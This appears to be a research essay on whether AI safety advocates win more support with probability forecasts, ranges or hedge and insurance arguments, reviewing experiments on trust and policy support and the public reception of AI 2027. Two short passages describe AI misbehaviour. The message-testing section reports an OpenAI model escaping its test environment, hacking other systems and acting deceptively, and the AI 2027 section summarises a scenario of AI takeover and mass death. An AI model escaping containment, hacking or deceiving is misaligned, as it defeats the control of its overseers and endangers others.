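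Fan charts only slightly corrected people's overconfidence. In the main experiment, participants gave a range that they thought would almost certainly include the true inflation rate. Most of these ranges were narrower than the range covering just the middle half of past inflation figures. A 90% fan chart widened participants' ranges by about a tenth of the width of that middle-half range.

For AI, this kind of protection matters most to people who predict dates. Someone who says that superhuman AI will arrive in 2027 can be visibly wrong in 2028, just as inflation forecasts visibly miss every year. A forecast of a 10% chance of an accident within ten years can't miss in the same way, because the forecaster thought ten years without an accident was the most likely outcome.

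### When a range works better from the start

A Canadian study, *The Effect of Inflation Uncertainty on Household Expectations and Spending* (Kostyshyna and Petersen, 2025), found that adding a range to a forecast helped straight away. Kostyshyna and Petersen surveyed 5,082 people in April and May 2020. Respondents expected 7.9% inflation over the next year on average, while the Bank of Canada was forecasting 2%. Randomly chosen groups received different facts about inflation, such as the bank's forecast alone or with a 95% confidence interval.

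Every kind of information lowered people's expectations, by between 0.25 and 0.8 percentage points. The bank's forecast lowered them significantly more when it included the interval.

The difference from the British result may come from what people believed beforehand. The Canadians were very unsure about inflation. The middle half of the outcomes they considered possible spanned 6.6 percentage points on average, so the bank's interval made inflation look more predictable than they had thought. The British participants were overconfident, and a fan chart made inflation look less predictable. Ranges for AI risk could have either effect. A range of "1% to 30%" may inform a board member who has no idea how likely an accident is, while a colleague who has already settled on 2% may learn only that the safety director is unsure.

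The range's advantage didn't last in Canada either. About two thirds of the people who had received information answered a second survey six months later. Forecasts from the Bank of Canada and professional economists still affected the expectations of people who had seen them without a range. Kostyshyna and Petersen think simple information may be easier to remember. But among people with a university degree, inflation expectations after six months were 1.2 points lower if the information had included a range. Young people and those with less education responded better to precise figures.

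The study is unusual because it tracked what households spent, using a panel that records its members' shopping. Households that got the information with a range spent 3% more on everyday goods and 9% more on durable goods than those that got it without one. The format of a forecast can therefore change behaviour as well as survey answers. However, these households spent more because they had become less worried about inflation, whereas an advocate of AI safety wants people to pay for protection against something that worries them.

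### Officials and students at the climate talks

Ministers and directors may not respond to forecasts the way households do. At the 2015 Paris climate conference, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries for *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*. Over half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegations.

The policymakers first estimated how likely the world was to warm by less than 2°C, by 2–3°C, by 3–4°C or by more than 4°C by 2100. They then saw what 30 climate models predicted for a particular path of emissions, and estimated the probabilities again for that path. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three charts:

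- a box covering the central 90% of the models' predictions, with a line at the average
- the same box, with a dot for each model outside it
- the same box, with a dot for every model.

Most policymakers moved towards the models' predictions, but not very far. Only 19% adopted the predictions almost exactly, while 61% moved towards them and 18% didn't change any of their four estimates. On average, the policymakers' new estimates were closer to their earlier ones than to the models' predictions. Some caution was reasonable, since a negotiator might know of disputes about the models.

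The chart with a dot for every model worked best. Policymakers who saw it were more likely to move their estimates towards the predictions, except for warming above 4°C. They found it slightly more informative than the plain box, but no more credible than the other charts.

Bosetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with European business students who were preparing to play negotiators in a simulation. The paper gives their number as 140 in one place and 113 in another. The students began with beliefs similar to the policymakers' but changed them more, and 25% adopted the models' predictions almost exactly. The choice of chart made no significant difference. Testing only the students would have wrongly suggested that policymakers readily accept climate forecasts and that the format doesn't matter to them.

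The policymakers were more confident in their original estimates than the students were, with a median of 5 on a seven-point scale compared with 4. Negotiators changed their estimates even less than the other policymakers did. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that they may have been reluctant to depart from their country's official position, in which the students had no real stake. An AI company's directors may be similarly reluctant to change their position if they have already told investors that its products are safe.

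All three charts showed a range, so this experiment can't show whether policymakers prefer a range to a single number. It does suggest that an advocate should show officials the individual estimates behind a range. For the 2023 survey of AI researchers, that would mean plotting a dot for each of the 1,321 answers as well as stating that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%.

However, dots alone can mislead. One chart that McMahon and colleagues tested showed nine forecasters' central predictions as dots, with no range around them. Many people thought it showed little uncertainty, although forecasters can agree closely and all be wrong. The Paris chart had a box as well as dots, which may have helped people read it correctly.

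### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Inflation and climate experiments mostly measure whether people adopt a forecast, not whether they trust the forecaster. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) measured trust directly in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence explaining that the true figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated their trust on a seven-point scale:

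| | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The differences between the first two rows were not significant, but the verbal warning reduced trust in both the number and the source. The pooled results of the first four experiments were similar. A range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and had almost no effect on trust in the source. A verbal warning lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21.

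In the second experiment, doubling or halving the range didn't change how uncertain people thought the number was, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with. So an advocate can't assume that an audience will see a range of 1–30% as wide. She may need to explain that the programme would be a waste of money at one end and a bargain at the other.

In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website rated a real article about unemployment. Some versions gave the rate as 3.9%, and one added that it was between 3.7% and 4.1%. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but it didn't significantly change their trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. This is reassuring for anyone who shares Manski's dislike of false certainty, though none of the five experiments found that admitting uncertainty increased trust.

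The third experiment tested seven ways of expressing uncertainty about a fall in unemployment. Giving an estimate with a range didn't significantly reduce trust in the number, but giving a range without a central estimate reduced it by about half a point on the seven-point scale. Neither format significantly reduced trust in the civil servants responsible for the figures. If people respond to forecasts the same way, the safety director would do better to say "about 10%, but it could be anywhere from 1% to 30%" than to give only the range. The hedge argument doesn't need the 10%, but including it might make the range more believable.

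All of these experiments were about present or past facts, such as how many people had jobs. Van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to deal with. They also cite research in which people's views on climate change or gun laws influenced how they interpreted an ambiguous range. A sceptic might hear "1% to 30%" and remember the 1%. In the experiment on migration, though, people who liked immigration and people who disliked it reacted to the uncertainty in much the same way.

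In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to produce the estimate, meant that the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour. His colleagues had agreed on the phrase, but when he asked what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. Paul Christiano's warning of a "meaningful risk" from AI also lets readers choose their own number. That can help him avoid an argument about probabilities, but two people who agree with him may have very different levels of risk in mind.

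### A forecast with a year in its title

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) shows what can happen when a forecast made as a range reaches the public as a single number. The scenario describes how AI might automate coding in early 2027 and far surpass people at every cognitive task by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.

The title *AI 2027* contains only one year, but its authors didn't think 2027 was more likely than not. Although it was their most likely single year, they thought AI could also arrive much later, so their median (the date by which they gave it a 50% chance) was after 2027. They published detailed forecasts with their uncertainty, and *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

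The scenario drew more attention than its authors expected. In AXRP's podcast episode *50* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says some readers were annoyed that 2027 wasn't the authors' median. He thinks the title was one reason so many people focused on the date. He also thinks many people correctly learned that powerful AI could arrive soon, and that a concrete story made the danger feel more real than an abstract argument would have.

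Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, then changed their forecasts several times. The table gives their median forecasts for when AI will match or beat the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

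The first three rows come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which AI Futures Project wrote in January to correct the press. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* was typical of the coverage, reporting that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027". The group objected that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with a new median or a similar figure, which exaggerated the change. Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI had moved by less than three years. The group also objected to the suggestion that it had ever been confident about 2027, though it admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians very prominently.

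Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed direction and moved the group's medians about a year and a half earlier, because AI had improved at coding faster than the group expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved them slightly earlier again.

The scenario has also been more accurate than the January headlines implied. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the predicted speed. By August, their estimate was 70–90%. They were grading their own work, but the scenario's predictions are specific enough for other people to check. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that most forecasters underestimated progress over roughly the same period, and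 that superforecasters did so the most.

It is much harder to tell how the changes of date affected the authors' credibility, because no survey seems to have measured trust in them before and after January. The headlines probably left some readers thinking that an alarming prediction had failed. But the authors kept their access to the press. In July, they gave Axios an early look at their next essay, which proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, and Axios' *First look* (2026) introduced them as the group whose first essay Vice President JD Vance had read. This is evidence of continued attention but not necessarily of trust, since journalists also cover people they don't believe.

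The case resembles the Bank of England experiment in some ways. *AI 2027* had a range, but many people saw only a year, so the range gave little protection when the forecast changed. Putting a range in an appendix is not enough. Putting it in the title might have worked better, although *AI 2027 to 2040* would probably have attracted fewer readers. Advocates may have to trade off attention now against trust later.

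Part of the authors' message didn't depend on the date. In January they repeated that superintelligence "might be built soon" and that people should therefore prepare for it. Moving a median from 2028 to 2030 hardly affects that argument, since building a safety programme also takes years. Readers who had accepted it as a hedge argument had little reason to change their minds in January, and less than those who had accepted it because of the year 2027.

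### Would a trusted range win the money?

Apart from the Canadian shopping data, these studies measured what people believed or whom they trusted, and none asked anyone to approve a budget. Belief may not be enough to win support for spending, since Bechtel and Mannino found that Americans who thought a disaster was more likely weren't significantly more willing to pay to prepare for it.

A range forecast describes how likely the harm is, but it doesn't show that protection is worth buying despite the uncertainty, as a hedge argument must. The safety director's $100 million programme would remove a tenth of the risk of a $20 billion accident. That reduction is worth $20 million if the chance of the accident is 1%, and $600 million if it is 30%. The programme breaks even at a 5% chance, which lies inside her range, so two board members could trust the range completely and still vote in opposite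 ways.

She could settle the matter with a narrower range. If the board accepted that the chance was between 6% and 30%, the programme would be worth at least $120 million, and nobody would need to pick a single number. If she can't rule out 1%, she has to explain why the higher figures deserve enough weight to justify the programme, or ask for a cheaper one. A $20 million programme that removed the same tenth of the risk would be worth its price even at the bottom of her original range.

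## Does calling a policy insurance win support for it?

The safety director could leave out the probabilities and tell her board that the $100 million is insurance. To test whether this works better than a forecast, researchers would have to describe the same programme at the same price in both ways, show each description to a random half of an audience, and compare how many people in each half pay. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on AI or any other risk, so all the evidence is indirect.

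### An uncertain message about AI

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, came closest to testing this. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Most participants read a pessimistic, balanced or optimistic statement about automation and AI by an imaginary politician, and a control group read nothing. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain, described possible gains and losses, and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers.

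In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions about AI. The table shows how each statement changed those shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

The balanced statement increased support for intervention but made people less willing to act themselves. This is weaker evidence against arguments that admit uncertainty than it seems, because nearly all of the lost signatures came from the petition in favour of promoting AI. Signing of the petition for protecting workers fell by only 1.4 points, which could be chance. The balanced statement also wasn't a hedge argument, because it left open whether AI would do harm or good.

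The study also shows that people may not do what they say they will. About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer had any detectable effect on the policies they wanted.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested forecasts instead. In March 2024, according to ScienceBlog, they surveyed 2,440 American adults, most of whom read a prediction that "transformative AI" would take people's jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier dates generally didn't make people more worried, or more willing to support job retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Reading any of the three predictions increased worry about unemployment but didn't change people's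 views on policy. An advocate who names an early date therefore risks being wrong and may gain no support. But both experiments were about jobs, and people may respond differently to the prospect of a catastrophe.

### New reasons for the same policy

Climate researchers have spent years testing whether giving a different reason for a policy makes it more popular. *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) reports two experiments with about 1,700 Americans. Some people read the usual reason for cutting emissions, which is to reduce the risks of climate change. Others read that it would create jobs and innovation, strengthen communities or improve health. None of these other reasons reliably increased support for government action or people's willingness to act themselves, even among climate sceptics.

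Bernauer and McGrath think people have already heard so many competing claims about climate change that one more short text makes little difference. They suggest that a short text may still influence people who know little about the subject or have weak opinions about it. Messages about AI could therefore be more effective than those about climate, since many people know little about AI. In Battiston and colleagues' survey, only 24% of the control group knew that chatbots work by prediction. The climate experiments also replaced an argument about risk with arguments about other things, whereas the hedge and forecast arguments are both about risk.

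Energy security is closer to insurance. Lindahl, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions*, asked 12,325 people in six European countries to rate three energy policies. Half first read that Europe needed to secure its future energy supply after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the rest read that it needed to avoid further climate change after floods and droughts. Average support was 4.79 out of 7 with the energy introduction and 4.76 with the climate one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

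Some groups reacted in opposite ways, which can't be seen in the averages. Compared with the energy introduction, the climate introduction raised support among people who saw climate as the most important recent crisis and lowered it among people more concerned about the economy or immigration. A safety director who knows her board well might therefore gain support by choosing a description that suits its members, even if the same description would not help a national campaign.

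A message can also backfire with the audience it was written for. *Political framing for climate policy support* (Lindahl, Engström and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,520 Swedes that introduced transport policies with phrases taken from real party politics. The left-green version spoke of a fossil-free welfare state and a just transition. Left-leaning voters who read it supported the policies less than those who read a neutral introduction. The right-liberal version, about growth and value for money, had little effect on right-leaning voters. Describing AI safety in the language of prudent business won't necessarily win over business people.

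Some experiments have found that support for a policy depends on the reason given for it. The Swedish paper cites a 2018 study by Feldman and Hart, in which American Republicans supported low-carbon energy policies less when the stated purpose was to limit climate change than when it was to cut pollution or improve energy security. Democrats showed no such difference.

### Explaining what the money buys

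Advocates may do better to explain how a policy works than to look for a new reason to support it. *Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2024) surveyed about 40,000 people in 20 countries. Some watched a video about how climate change would affect their country. Others watched one explaining a ban on combustion-engine cars, a carbon tax with cash payments and a green infrastructure programme, including how much each would cut emissions and who would gain or lose. The policy video increased support for these policies, while the climate impacts video made little difference.

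The survey answers suggest why. People's support for a policy depended mainly on whether they thought it would work, hurt poorer households or hurt their own. Worry about climate change did not significantly predict support, since most people were already worried. AI is different because some board members may not believe there is a serious danger, and explaining the programme won't do much to win their support.

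The video about climate impacts did make people more willing to donate and sign a petition. A frightening message may therefore be more useful to a charity raising donations than to a minister proposing a budget.

Even a good explanation may have only a temporary effect. *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation* (Fang and Innocenti, 2024) reports an experiment with 2,688 Americans that used videos to explain a carbon tax, correct mistaken beliefs about how much other people support climate action, or do both. Support rose at first, but the gain faded within several months. That fading matters more to a government institute that needs new money every year than to a safety director whose board votes the same afternoon.

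An alarming message can even make a remedy seem less worthwhile. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked 97 Americans to read extracts from three articles about catastrophic AI risk. Afterwards, the readers had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and were less confident that testing could make AI safe. Someone who thinks testing is useless has no reason to pay for it, however frightened they are of AI. The result is tentative, because the study compared these readers only with their own earlier answers and asked different questions about testing before and after.

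### What "insurance" brings to mind

The Week's *Do climate skeptics believe in insurance?* recommends asking climate sceptics whether they believe in insurance instead of whether they believe in science. This is appealing because people can agree to insure a house without agreeing on how likely a fire is. The article argues for using the comparison but doesn't test whether it works.

The think tank Third Way surveyed 1,000 likely voters. Sagatelova, Becker and de la Fuente report in *Have Rising Insurance Rates Made Americans More Supportive of Climate Action?* that messages about the rising cost of home insurance did little to increase support for climate action. The survey is less relevant here than it sounds, because those messages were about insurance bills and didn't present climate policy itself as insurance.

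People are often reluctant to buy insurance against rare disasters. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 American homeowners in areas prone to floods or earthquakes for *Disaster Insurance Protection* (1978). Many had no cover, although the government heavily subsidised flood insurance. Most people insure their homes and cars, but mortgage lenders and the law often require it, so this is weak evidence of what they would choose.

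*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (Paul Slovic and colleagues, 1977) found in laboratory experiments that people were more willing to insure against a likely small loss than an unlikely large one, even when the expected loss and the premium were the same. Risk-averse people would be expected to prefer insuring against the large loss. One explanation is that people treat a probability as zero once it falls below some threshold. *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993) found that when a loss was very unlikely, some people bid nothing for insurance while others bid far more than the expected loss. A board could include both kinds of people.

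If some directors ignore small probabilities, a forecast that covers a long enough period could work better than a hedge argument. Kunreuther has recommended telling homeowners their cumulative risk over many years. A 1% chance of a flood each year becomes a 22% chance of at least one flood in 25 years. The safety director's 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, and a board that would ignore the annual figure might take the ten-year one seriously.

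People often buy insurance after a disaster, as companies tried to do when Covid-19 appeared. The economist Justin Gallagher found in *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) that purchases of flood insurance jumped in American communities in the year after a flood, then gradually fell back to their old level. Purchases also rose in communities that had escaped the flood but shared a television market with the flooded ones, though the increase was only a third as large.

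Calling AI safety "insurance" might remind a board of insurance policies it has turned down. Nobody seems to have tested whether the word has this effect.

The word "insurance" also suggests a promise to pay. In *Probabilistic Insurance* (1997), Wakker, Thaler and Tversky asked people about a policy with a 1% chance of not paying a valid claim. People wanted more than 20% off the premium, although the flaw reduced the policy's expected payout by only 1%. The safety director's programme would leave nine tenths of the accident risk in place. A director who thinks of it as insurance could reasonably conclude that it is a terrible policy. A fire inspection would be a more accurate comparison, since nobody expects an inspection to pay for the damage.

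### Tests of messages about AI

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups with liberal and conservative men and women, who recorded their reactions as they listened to messages about AI. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first round relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

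In the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Warnings about future catastrophes now seemed plausible to them. This fits the evidence from flood insurance that people respond more to events than to predictions.

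But the focus groups are weak evidence. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, and it had no control group. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement.

The first round's result was more useful to hedge advocates. Participants supported six proposed measures, including government testing, incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes, so they evidently didn't need to accept a forecast of disaster first. But these were mostly rules for companies, and participants gave up nothing by supporting them.

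In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should talk about harms people can easily imagine. They showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time from a set of 18 and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

This method ranks messages without measuring whether they change people's minds, so all of them might increase support, or none might. Winning support with a message about jobs also creates a problem for the safety director, because people worried about unemployment may want money for retraining, which does nothing to prevent a $20 billion accident.

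At a Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares presented the case from his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one of the strongest forecast arguments. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. The respondents' average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

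These people had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, and there was no comparison group. They may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the researchers. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs. Field also found that short readings didn't significantly change AI experts' beliefs, so a message that works on the public may fail with a company's technical staff.

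The answers from before the talk are more interesting for the hedge argument because they show people with quite different forecasts supporting the same goal, even in this worried audience. At that point, 93% already agreed that the risk should be a global priority, but only 57% put it at 40% or higher, so at least 36% supported making it a priority while giving a lower estimate.

A much larger study links uncertainty with caution. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those that put innovation first. The preference for safety was stronger among people who thought AI's effects on society were unpredictable. This is encouraging for hedge advocates, but it is a correlation, so telling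 people that AI is unpredictable might not make them more cautious. The preference for safety was weaker among highly educated, well-paid managers and professionals, who resemble the safety director's board more than the average voter does.

A vivid story can increase support for protection without including a probability. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system, described in *The As-If Machine*, that helps people write about how an event would affect their own lives. In one experiment with 894 Americans, some used it to imagine a cyberattack on satellites, and others read an expert's scenario on the same subject. Those who wrote their own stories supported spending on satellite security more, by about half a standard deviation. But in a similar experiment on science funding, with 1,007 people, the stories increased support by only 0.16 standard deviations.

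The safety director could borrow this idea by asking each board member to write down what they would do the morning after a $20 billion accident, then presenting either a hedge argument or a forecast. But Ashkinaze and colleagues measured opinions rather than spending, so the exercise might make the accident feel real without leading anyone to spend money on preventing it.

### An experiment that would settle the question

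A direct test should include company directors, government officials and members of the public, and analyse them separately. At the Paris climate conference, policymakers responded to forecasts differently from students, so results from one group may not apply to another. Everyone would read the same description of a safety programme, including its price and the share of the risk it would remove. The researchers would then randomly add one of these messages:

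| Message | Added text |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing |
| Point forecast | There is a 10% chance of a $20 billion accident within ten years |
| Range forecast | The chance of that accident is between 1% and 30% |
| Hedge | The danger is growing and could cost $20 billion, but nobody knows how likely it is |
| Hedge called insurance | The hedge text, with the programme described as insurance |

Comparing the hedge message with and without the word "insurance" would show what the word adds. Comparing the plain hedge with the point forecast would test which argument is more persuasive. Some people should see a point forecast of 2% instead of 10%, because otherwise the hedge might do better or worse only because of the number the researchers chose.

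The researchers could also vary the evidence behind each message. *Communicating scientific uncertainty in the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Adams, Ratcliff and colleagues, 2024) combined high or low uncertainty with support based on experts, the threat itself or a precedent. An AI version could pair each argument with either a real incident or a warning from experts. This would show whether the hedge argument is convincing without something like the Hugging Face incident.

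Half of the participants should also read a critic's reply, since real boards and voters hear both sides. The Swedish paper describes a 2022 experiment in which Fremstad and colleagues made a carbon tax much more popular by adding cash payments. The gain disappeared when people also read arguments for and against the tax and learned who supported each side.

The main outcome should be a decision in which supporting AI safety means giving up money for something else. Members of the public could receive a $10 bonus and choose how much of it to give to AI safety research. Officials could each decide how to divide a $100,000 grant between AI safety and other public dangers, and the researchers would carry out one of those decisions, chosen at random. The researchers could also offer companies an outside safety test at a reduced price, vary the argument in the offer letter, and count how many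 companies pay.

The public version would be fairly easy to run. If 40% of people donate after reading a forecast, the researchers would need about 1,500 people per message to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45%. Company directors are much harder to recruit. With only 100 per message, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that the messages work equally well.

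The researchers should ask participants for money again a year later, since the effects of messages often fade. They could first remind everyone that no major accident had happened. If giving then fell among people who had read the forecast but not among those who had read the hedge argument, the hedge argument would have an advantage that a single survey can't detect.
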